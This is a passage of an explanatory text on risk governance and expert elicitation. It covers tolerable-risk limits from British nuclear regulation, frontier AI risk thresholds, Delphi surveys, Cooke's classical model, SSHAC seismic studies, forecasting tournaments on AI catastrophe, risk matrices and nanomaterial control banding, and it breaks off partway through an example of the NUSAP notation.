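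IRGC (2017) described many risks as complex, uncertain and even ambiguous. Its framework matches each of these difficulties with a type of discussion, each involving a wider range of participants than the last.

| Problem | What is in doubt | Purpose of the discussion | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little | Applying routine controls | Agency staff and those who carry out the controls |
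| Complex | How causes produce effects | Establishing the facts | Agency staff and outside experts |
| Uncertain | How likely or serious the harm is, even after research | Deciding how much precaution is worth its cost | The same people, with industry and directly affected groups |
| Ambiguous | What the evidence means, or which values should count | Finding common ground on values and aims | All of these, with representatives of the public |

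FoodNavigator's *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003) reported some of Renn's own examples. He classed industrial plants with hazardous materials as complex risks and "green" biotechnology, which includes genetically modified crops, as an uncertain risk. But he also listed genetic engineering among the controversial risks that need public discussion, so the same crop could belong in both groups. The scheme works better for sorting the questions that a technology raises than for classifying the whole technology.

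### A model that might help with biological weapons

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model, and its tests suggest the model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Specialists call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

Some questions are simple. For example, company staff can check whether the agreed filters on dangerous requests are working. How much the model would help is a complex question. To answer it, virologists, weapons specialists and AI testers would have to agree on an experiment, such as comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet. They should also agree beforehand on which result would count as worrying.

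Even a good experiment would leave a lot of uncertainty, because success in a laboratory exercise doesn't show how many people want to make a weapon or how many would get past the remaining obstacles. The company and the experts would now need to bring in public-health agencies and the biologists who hope to use the model for vaccine research. Together they could discuss whether to limit biological help to verified users or delay the release.

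The decision is also ambiguous, because an epidemic could kill people who have never used the model. Virologists have no special authority on whether it is fair for those people to bear any extra risk for the sake of faster medical research or the company's revenue. Representatives of the public can discuss this question without seeing dangerous details, provided the experts explain the range of their estimates and why they disagree.

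An early discussion might even change the question that analysts study. "Should we release the model?" could mean offering it through the company's own servers, with the option to withdraw it later, or publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which nobody can take back. Participants who noticed this could ask for a separate risk estimate for each option.

The weak point of this approach is that whoever classifies a decision largely determines who gets a say. A company that classes the whole decision as complex needs to consult only experts. The National Research Council committee wanted agencies to discuss their diagnosis with affected people and revise it as they went along. An AI developer usually classifies the decision itself, often while hurrying to release the model.

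### How Britain set limits on nuclear risk

After these discussions, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. British officials faced this question when the state electricity board wanted to build a reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry from 1983 to 1985, in which opponents could question the board's witnesses about safety. His 1987 report supported the reactor and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power stations.

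The HSE published a proposal in 1988, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. It used "tolerable" for a risk that people will live with to get certain benefits, as long as they are confident that someone is controlling it properly. The limits took the form of a person's chance of being killed in a year:

- 1 in 1,000 for workers
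- 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to any large industrial hazard
- 1 in 100,000 for members of the public living near a new nuclear power station

Below about one in a million, the HSE regarded a risk as broadly acceptable and would not usually press for further reductions.

The HSE chose these figures partly by looking at risks people already ran. The limit for workers was close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations, and 1 in 10,000 was close to the average chance of dying in a road accident. As with Chauncey Starr's method, the weakness is that people may run a risk without thinking it acceptable. The consultation let them say so, but written comments on an official draft are a limited form of deliberation, and the HSE kept the final decision.

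British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, even if they already meet the limit. Under a 1949 court ruling about a miner's death, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A hypothetical plant might have 1,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year. Over 40 years, that comes to 0.4 expected deaths. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.2 deaths, which is worth £400,000 if officials value preventing one death at £2 million. If the filter costs £600,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator would probably still have to install it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

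### Who sets the limits for AI

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They said that governments should have some input, but each company would choose its own thresholds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested that a company first state how much risk it considers tolerable, then use this to work out which capabilities call for more safeguards. Day to day, the company would rely mainly on these capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They thought regulators should ultimately set the tolerable level of risk.

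Regulators could not copy the British figures unchanged. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would just meet the British limit for large industrial hazards. Under a limit on individual risk, this is equivalent to 1 in 10,000 people dying every year in separate accidents. To address this problem, the HSE added a criterion for disasters in 2001. It proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A threshold for frontier AI would also need to cover much larger disasters.

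The European Union requires companies to explain their limits on AI risk but does not set those limits. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. These tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. Developers must also justify their criteria for accepting a risk, allow a safety margin, hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 similarly requires large developers to publish their approach to thresholds but does not set the thresholds.

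In 2026 developers still mostly choose how much risk other people will bear. This is roughly as if the electricity board had written the safety limits for Sizewell B and the HSE had checked its reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI Office can challenge a company's case. British regulators could also compare their limits with a calculated accident frequency, and no AI regulator has an equally dependable figure. The lack of such a figure is a good reason to use capability thresholds in daily decisions, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose the level of risk, since the company gets much of the benefit and people outside it bear most of the harm.

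### Cost, delay and vagueness

The National Research Council committee expected agencies to object to the cost of its approach. It replied that most decisions need little or no extra effort, and that early discussion can save money by steering analysts towards the questions that matter. This is persuasive for the largest disputes, because early workshops would cost little compared with the billions of dollars a nuclear-waste programme has spent on studies. But the committee couldn't show that deliberation would have saved that money. In *Deliberation*, it admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about what works, and most attempts to measure the effects of participation came later.

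A harder problem is that some people, and sometimes agencies themselves, ask for more analysis or discussion because they gain from postponing a decision. The committee thought that these tactics often come from people whose main concerns the agency has excluded, and that they would become less common if the agency listened to those people earlier. It also advised organisers to get participants to agree in advance on a deadline or a voting rule, such as a "half veto", which lets any two participants together block a decision.

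These rules can control stalling by participants, but they don't bind anyone who stays away. One important party declined to join the drinking-water negotiation and then persuaded the US Senate to pass amendments that overrode the result. In California, the governor distanced himself from a long and costly public exercise to rank environmental risks after trade organisations complained about the weight it gave to social welfare. The committee suggested that governments might make some results legally binding in advance, but said it had not examined the advantages and disadvantages. Without a measure like this, an AI company could ignore a deliberation about its model and release the model anyway.

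The strongest objection is vagueness. The committee declined to provide a checklist because decisions differ too much for one procedure to suit them all. That is reasonable, but it allows an agency to hold a few meetings and claim to have followed the advice. The criteria don't entirely prevent this, because they depend partly on whether participants are satisfied. A determined opponent can refuse to be satisfied, and an organiser can invite people who are easy to please. The HSE's consultation was much less ambitious, but it produced limits that anyone could compare with a plant's calculated risk. An AI regulator that adopts the committee's approach should therefore specify at the outset who must take part and what they must produce, such as a published risk threshold.

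## Turning expert judgement into usable estimates

A risk threshold is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk, and for frontier AI most estimates come from experts. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, and combining them. In an informal meeting, by contrast, a senior professor or a confident talker might sway the others, and afterwards nobody could tell how sure each expert had been. The hard part of elicitation is deciding what to do when the experts disagree. The organisers can ask them to reconsider, give more weight to those who perform better on test questions, or keep the disagreement in the final estimate.

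### Anonymous rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It has four steps:

1. A facilitator gives all the experts the same briefing and questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down the reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers or stand by them. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle or the agreed number of rounds is over.

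Suppose five biologists estimate the chance that a novice could finish a certain laboratory task with an AI model's help. Four answer between 5% and 15%, and one answers 60%. In the second round, they all read an anonymous comment that the model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Two of the four hadn't known this and raise their estimates to 40%. Delphi is meant to let experts learn from each other and revise their estimates in this way. But the biologist who answered 60% might also come down to 40%, just because it is uncomfortable to be so far from everyone else. Anonymity reduces that pressure without removing it, and readers can't tell from the final figures which changes had a good reason behind them.

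Delphi is also slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and that the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. They tried replacing the experts with language models. In each panel, five copies of one model played different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and a model also acted as the facilitator.

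Their results show that agreement among specialists played by the same model can be misleading. On questions about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), these specialists differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. When two different models played the same specialist, the gap between them fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the differences between models.

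### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

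Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities such as deception or self-copying (21.5%) and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With pragmatic measures, both figures fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

These probabilities are very high. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, which is 100 times the frequency at which Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat an accident with 50 deaths as intolerable. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something less tangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. One expert may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a very expensive computer failure. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, as in the earlier example of the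 filter, a million deaths correspond to £2 trillion, more than 20 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not be equivalent, and warn against adding up the 18 probabilities, since the catastrophes could overlap.

The choice of experts may also have pushed the figures up. Some participants nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, only 20% completed the survey. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The participants were also specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

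The experts also used five-point scales to rate who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. Experts mostly agreed about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

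On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the figure a regulator would most want to know. They disagreed more about risks with no historical rate, such as misaligned AI, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime. Further rounds could clear up misunderstandings about definitions, but they could not supply the missing historical rates. Disagreements about responsibility, by contrast, were largely about values. For instance, experts may agree on how a cloud company's computers contributed to an accident and still disagree about whether the company should answer for it.

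### Scoring the experts

Delphi doesn't check experts' answers against reality. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, built such a check into his "classical model". Experts answer the questions that matter for the decision, along with test questions from the same field. The analyst already knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

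For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th, and a 95% chance that it is below the 95th. The three numbers create four intervals, and if the expert's judgement of uncertainty is accurate, the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With ten test questions, two experts might get these results:

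| | Below the 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The analyst measures how far each expert is from the expected proportions. If N is the number of questions, pₖ the expected share of true values in interval k, and sₖ the actual share, the distance is:

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

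For the two experts, this gives:

A: D = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45)] ≈ 0.89

B: D = 20 × [0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.45)] ≈ 27.25

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would be at least this far off by chance. Analysts calculate this p-value from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A scores about 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require splitting a true value between intervals. Expert B scores about 0.000005, because only two of the ten true values fell within B's ranges, when about nine should have.

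An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the interval that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this whole range that an expert's interval k takes up, the information in the answer is:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

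Suppose the question asks for a percentage and the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04. The analyst averages these scores over the questions. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale.)

The expert's weight is then:

w = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

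At a cut-off of 0.05, expert B gets no weight. In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*). The analyst scales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. The formula also discourages tactical answers, because over many questions experts can expect the most weight if they state what they believe.

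Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they usually have more effect on an expert's weight. Information scores matter mainly when comparing experts who are both reasonably well calibrated. In a teaching example from TU Delft, one fictional expert has a calibration score of 0.608 and an information score of 0.558, and another has 0.327 and 1.354. The second gets 57% of the weight and the first gets 43%, because the second expert's ranges are much narrower. A third has the highest information score but a calibration score of 0.00004, and gets almost no weight.

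### Does performance weighting work?

Experts' calibration needs to be checked. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) found that 73% of 322 experts from earlier studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Many of these experts were leading specialists, but people can know a subject well and still misjudge how wrong they might be about it.

Cooke and Goossens compared ways of combining experts across 45 panels, on subjects from reactor accidents to volcanoes. Performance weighting did better than both a plain average and the best single expert in 27 panels, and in 15 it gave all the weight to one expert. The plain average did best in one panel and the best single expert in two. The plain average was usually only slightly less well calibrated than the performance-weighted estimate, but it produced much wider ranges. A decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid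 overconfidence therefore loses less by averaging than the panel counts suggest.

In those comparisons, analysts scored the combined estimates on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. A fairer test uses questions the analysts held back, and performance weighting passed that test in 26 of 33 later studies. This still doesn't prove that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones, whose answers nobody can check at the time. Cooke and Goossens accept that it would count heavily against the method if differences between experts did not persist beyond the test questions.

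The scores are rough. Hanea and Nane say the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions, and recommend at least 15. They also describe two experts whose answers differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians exactly matched the true values scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the model counts how many true values fall in each interval and gives no credit for a median that is close or even exactly right. A gap like that doesn't show a real difference in skill, but the gap between 0.83 and 0.000005 does, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least eight times out of ten less than once in a million attempts.

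If analysts can't find suitable test questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them to give up performance weighting. They could instead give equal weight to experts from each stakeholder group, or try to map the range of views among scientists. American earthquake specialists chose the second option.

### Why two earthquake studies disagreed

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each studied how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Neither had much data on large earthquakes there, so both relied on experts. The two studies' average estimates of the hazard differed significantly, and so did the judgements of individual experts within each study. This was awkward for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because engineers need to know how much shaking a plant must withstand.

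The commission, the Department of Energy and the institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to run such studies. The committee's main conclusion, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), was that the results differed more because of the procedures the organisers followed than because of technical differences.

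A hypothetical panel shows how much the weighting of experts can matter. Four experts think severe shaking will occur at a site once in 10,000 years, and the fifth thinks once in 100 years. If all five get equal weight, the average is about once in 480 years, and it depends almost entirely on the fifth expert. But suppose only one in 100 seismologists holds the fifth expert's view. If that view gets 1% of the weight, the average is about once in 5,000 years. The committee suggested this kind of reweighting for a panel meant to represent the whole scientific community.

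The lone expert may, however, be right. Cooke would judge that expert by performance on test questions, which is better evidence than the number of people who agree. But large earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare to provide many good test questions. The SSHAC procedure relies on argument instead, requiring the experts to defend their models against the available data.

### The four levels of a SSHAC study

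The procedure has four levels, which become more complex and expensive from Level 1 to Level 4. An organiser chooses a higher level when the scientific questions are harder or the consequences of error are greater.

| Level | What the study requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator, who may be one person or a small team, reviews the published data and models and decides how much weight each deserves. |
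| 2 | The integrator also contacts scientists who hold relevant data or have proposed competing models. |
| 3 | A team of integrators brings those scientists together in workshops to present and challenge the models, then builds the final model itself. |
| 4 | Several experts evaluate the evidence and each build an assessment. A facilitator leads their discussions and combines the results. |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describe three workshops in a Level 3 study. Participants discuss the important issues and available data in one workshop and alternative models in another. The integrators then draft a model and use the last workshop to get feedback on it. A peer-review panel follows the work as it happens, so it can object before the integrators finish.

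Participants may change their minds during the debate, but they don't have to agree. The 1997 committee wanted the final estimate to represent the views of the informed scientific community. Under the 2018 guidelines, it should represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, how the alternatives are spread around it, and the extremes the evidence allows. A view therefore counts only if it can be defended on technical grounds, however popular it is.

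Integrators keep several views because sparse data can fit several models. Cooke and Goossens say that scientists reach agreement through the scientific method, and that an elicitation can't produce it. The plant would have to withstand an earthquake whichever model is right, but if the integrators pressed everyone to accept the majority's model, the estimate would leave out the chance that the minority is right.

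The weakness is that someone has to decide which views are defensible. Careful records and peer review make it harder for the integrators to dismiss a view just because they dislike it. But people who disagree about AI catastrophe have much less common ground than seismologists, who share a body of physics and long records of earthquakes from other regions.

### Long arguments about AI catastrophe

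In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. In the final forecasts, the AI specialists' median probability that by 2100 AI would have killed at least a tenth of humanity within a period of a few years was 12%. The superforecasters' median was about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% and 0.4%.

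The participants might have needed more time with people who really disagreed with them. In 2023 the institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who spent weeks reading and questioning each other. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's figure was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

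Participants found some questions that events would settle by 2030, but expected the answers to close only a small part of the gap. Much of the gap came from more general beliefs, such as how quickly societies can change and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration to resolve the disagreements that their Delphi study left open. The participants' results are a reason to expect little from this method on the largest risks, although it may work better on narrower questions, such as how much a particular model would help a hacker.

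A single figure for a divided group can be almost meaningless. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which the Reactor Safety Study used for its control rods, is about 1.5%. Hardly anyone in either group held a view close to 1.5%, and a regulator could justify very different rules depending on which average they used. The SSHAC approach of reporting the whole range is more honest here, though it leaves the regulator with a harder decision.

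### Looking for test questions about AI

Performance weighting would give a regulator a reason to prefer one of the two groups, if analysts could find good test questions. They can't test the experts by waiting to count AI catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first would see a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99% chance. Ten years without one would therefore favour the second expert only slightly, and by then the AI systems would have changed completely.

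The classical model is also harder to apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a catastrophe will happen, because it usually deals with quantities, such as a number of cases or a sum of money. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to put test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, and scoring experts on yes-or-no questions takes many more test questions. An analyst could instead ask for the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks in a given year. Experts can express their uncertainty about that cost as a distribution, and the answer will eventually be known, at least roughly.

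According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions ask for a prediction in the same field. For a study of European vaccination rates in 2030, these could ask about figures that the World Health Organization will publish next month. Questions from a neighbouring field with answers already on record are a last resort, but analysts sometimes have to use a neighbouring field because their own has no data. One study, for example, asked about a parasite that had newly infected a species of oyster. The analysts had no data on that pair, so they tested the experts on other pairs of parasite and oyster.

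AI researchers can do something similar for parts of a risk model. For example, experts could predict how much an AI model helps novices in a laboratory trial before the results are published, or predict next year's reported losses from AI-enabled fraud. But the trial covers only one step towards an engineered pandemic, so predicting its result well is weak evidence that an expert can judge the chance of the pandemic itself.

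Lorenz and Fritz used test scores in cybersecurity as their checkable questions. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed a panel of simulated experts the other agents' results, and asked the panel to estimate the missing rate. Across three sets of tasks, the estimates from panels simulated by two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average.

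Most of this success came from the simulated experts knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation disappeared or turned negative on two of the three sets. The simulated experts were also overconfident, since their ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases. On the largest set of tasks, they made their biggest errors when the hidden agent was better than any they had seen, a situation that assessors of frontier AI often face.

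The same researchers compared their panels with two groups of human cybersecurity experts, who had estimated the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 percentage points of one human group on average. But the two human groups differed by 16.6 points, and there was no outcome data to show which was closer to the truth. The panel's agreement with one group is therefore encouraging, but only weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

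In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due and found that the specialists and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of AI ability, including performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%.

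This counts somewhat in the specialists' favour, because forecasters who are too slow to expect capable AI may also be too slow to expect danger from it. But the sceptics could have been wrong about mathematics and still be right that powerful AI will not kill a large part of humanity. A regulator could reasonably use such scores to weight estimates of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. It would do better to publish the range of defensible estimates of the probability that those abilities lead to a catastrophe, with the reasons for each, than to favour whichever group made the better forecasts about mathematics.

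## Rating risks without probabilities

When experts disagree about a probability by a factor of 100, or nobody has any data, organisations often sort risks into categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". This is quick, and people with no training in statistics can take part. But the ratings can be badly wrong without anyone noticing, because a word like "medium" doesn't show how someone arrived at it.

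### How a risk matrix gets the order wrong

The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. The user finds the row and column that fit a hazard and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. The World Health Organization uses risk matrices for disease outbreaks, and engineers, banks and counter-terrorism agencies have their own versions.

The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales gets a low rating, a risk that is high on both gets a high rating, and the other two cells are medium. Here are two risks:

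- Probability 0.1, severity 0.65: medium rating, product 0.065
- Probability 0.375, severity 0.375: low rating, product 0.14

The medium risk is less than half as large as the low one. In both cases the probability equals 0.75 minus the severity. If all of an organisation's risks follow this pattern, every medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is below 0.125. Every low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is at least 0.125. Using the matrix to compare a medium risk with a low one is then worse than tossing a coin, because the matrix always gives the wrong answer and the coin would be right half the time.

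A finer grid helps only up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out Cox's minimum conditions for a sensible matrix. Every red (top-rated) risk should be larger than every green (bottom-rated) one, and a small increase in probability and severity shouldn't turn a green risk straight into a red one. Risks of equal size should also get the same colour, at least at the extremes.

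The first condition alone means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Risks with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve would cut across any shared edge, leaving some green risks above it and some red risks below it. For a three-by-three matrix in three colours, only one colouring meets all the conditions: green in the whole lowest-severity column and lowest-probability row, red in the cell with the highest probability and severity, and yellow elsewhere. Even with this colouring, a risk with probability 0.95 and severity 0.3 is green (product 0.285), while one with 0.4 on both scales is yellow (product 0.16).

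Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on Canadian data for 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, a pattern that can make a matrix rank risks in the wrong order. The matrix still put the 12 infections in the right order, although those with a low rating differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. They found reversals only after adding hypothetical infections based on the trend in the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

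Their result is reassuring, but their "true" risks also relied on judgement, since they assigned each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. A defender of matrices could also, like Kaplan and Garrick, reject the product as the standard. A hospital, for example, may have good reason to worry more about a rare fatal infection than about a common mild one, but it should say how much more, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate preference from a mistake.

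### Protecting workers from untested nanomaterials

A safety officer normally measures how much of a substance is in the air and compares the result with an exposure limit. This didn't work for most nanoparticles in the 2000s. Scientists hadn't agreed whether the mass, the number or the total surface area of the particles mattered most, and they had very little toxicity data for setting a limit.

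Control banding uses a rough risk rating to choose a type of protection directly. In *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment*, Paik, Zalk and Swuste (2008) adapted a British scheme for ordinary chemicals into the CB Nanotool, a spreadsheet for laboratories. The user scores the severity of the material's hazard and the probability of exposure, each out of 100.

| Input | Highest score | Score if unknown |
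|---|---|---|
| **Severity: nanomaterial** | | |
| Surface reactivity, shape, diameter, solubility | 10 each | 7.5 each |
| Cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin harm | 7.5 each | 5.625 each |
| **Severity: the same substance in bulk** | | |
| Toxicity, based on its exposure limit | 10 | 7.5 |
| Cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin harm | 5 each | 3.75 each |
| **Probability of exposure** | | |
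| Amount handled | 25 | 18.75 |
| Dustiness or mistiness | 30 | 22.5 |
| Number of workers, frequency, duration | 15 each | 11.25 each |

The two totals lead to one of four risk levels:

| Severity | Extremely unlikely (0–25) | Less likely (26–50) | Likely (51–75) | Probable (76–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (76–100) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| High (51–75) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium (26–50) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
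| Low (0–25) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Level 1 requires general ventilation, level 2 a fume hood or local extraction, level 3 containment such as a sealed glove box, and level 4 a specialist's advice.

Suppose three people weigh 50 milligrams of a dusty, insoluble, tube-shaped material for two hours every week. The tubes are 15 nanometres wide, and the bulk substance is fairly harmless. Nobody has tested the tubes' surface reactivity or any of the four health effects that count towards the severity score. That score is 57.5, including 30 points for the untested properties, and the probability score is 62.5. The laboratory therefore needs containment. If tests later rule out the four health effects, severity falls to 35 and a fume hood is enough.

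An unknown factor scores 75% of the worst rating, because Paik and colleagues thought that assuming the worst would burden laboratories too much. A material with every factor unknown scores 75 on both scales and needs containment, and confirming a "high" on any factor moves it up to level 4. The rule gives a laboratory a reason to test a material it expects to be safe. The incentive is weaker for a material it suspects is dangerous, because "unknown" scores lower than "high".

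The grid can also produce reversals like Cox's. A severity score of 80 and a probability score of 5 lead to containment, while scores of 45 and 70 lead only to a fume hood, even though their product is almost eight times as large. The stricter control may be a sensible precaution against very toxic materials. The scores are also only points, so their product doesn't measure risk.

In a trial at two American research laboratories, existing protection met or exceeded the tool's recommended level in four of five operations. The fifth, in which staff handled ceramic powder in a fume hood, needed containment. Paik and colleagues described the tool's weights as educated guesses and took its agreement with local safety experts as some validation. That agreement shows only that the tool reproduces expert practice, and the experts also lacked the toxicity data.

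*A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* found that the ratings from four such tools, including the Control Banding Nanotool, differed from each other and from experimental data. *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* (Zalk, Paik and Chase, 2019) later checked the tool using air monitoring. Air samples can show whether particles escape, but not whether the severity scores are right. The main argument for the tool is that the alternative was often no risk assessment at all. Its developers noted in *Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool* that most nanomaterial producers in one survey did not do even a basic one.

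### A company-led framework

In 2007, the campaign group Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont published the Nano Risk Framework, which covered a material's whole life, from manufacture to disposal, whereas control banding protects workers in one room. A company using the framework describes the material and its uses, profiles its hazards and possible exposures, evaluates the risks, chooses controls, records its decision and reviews it when new information arrives. If data are missing, the company either gets them or assumes a reasonable worst case.

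DuPont tried the framework on three materials. One was iron nanoparticles for cleaning polluted groundwater. DuPont decided not to use them on its own sites until it knew more about what happened to the particles after use. So the procedure could lead a company to turn down a product, at least one that was not central to its business.

A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups had rejected the draft a few months before. They feared that a voluntary scheme would delay binding rules, and objected that a manufacturer was helping to write the standards for its own products while workers and the public had little say. Environmental Defense answered that companies were already selling nanomaterials and that the framework was no substitute for regulation. Both sides could be right, since a useful stopgap can also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. A more practical weakness was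 that the company itself judged which worst case was "reasonable", and no outsider had to review that judgment.

### Rating the evidence behind a number

Most evidence is partial, but with a rating such as "unknown", it can only be marked as present or absent. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a notation for showing how good a number is. The pedigree is a set of scores, commonly from 0 to 4, for how the number was produced.

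Imagine a trial in which 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, and a company wants to use the result to judge the risk of biological weapons. The entry might be:

- **Numeral:** 30
- **Unit:** percentage of novices who complete the task
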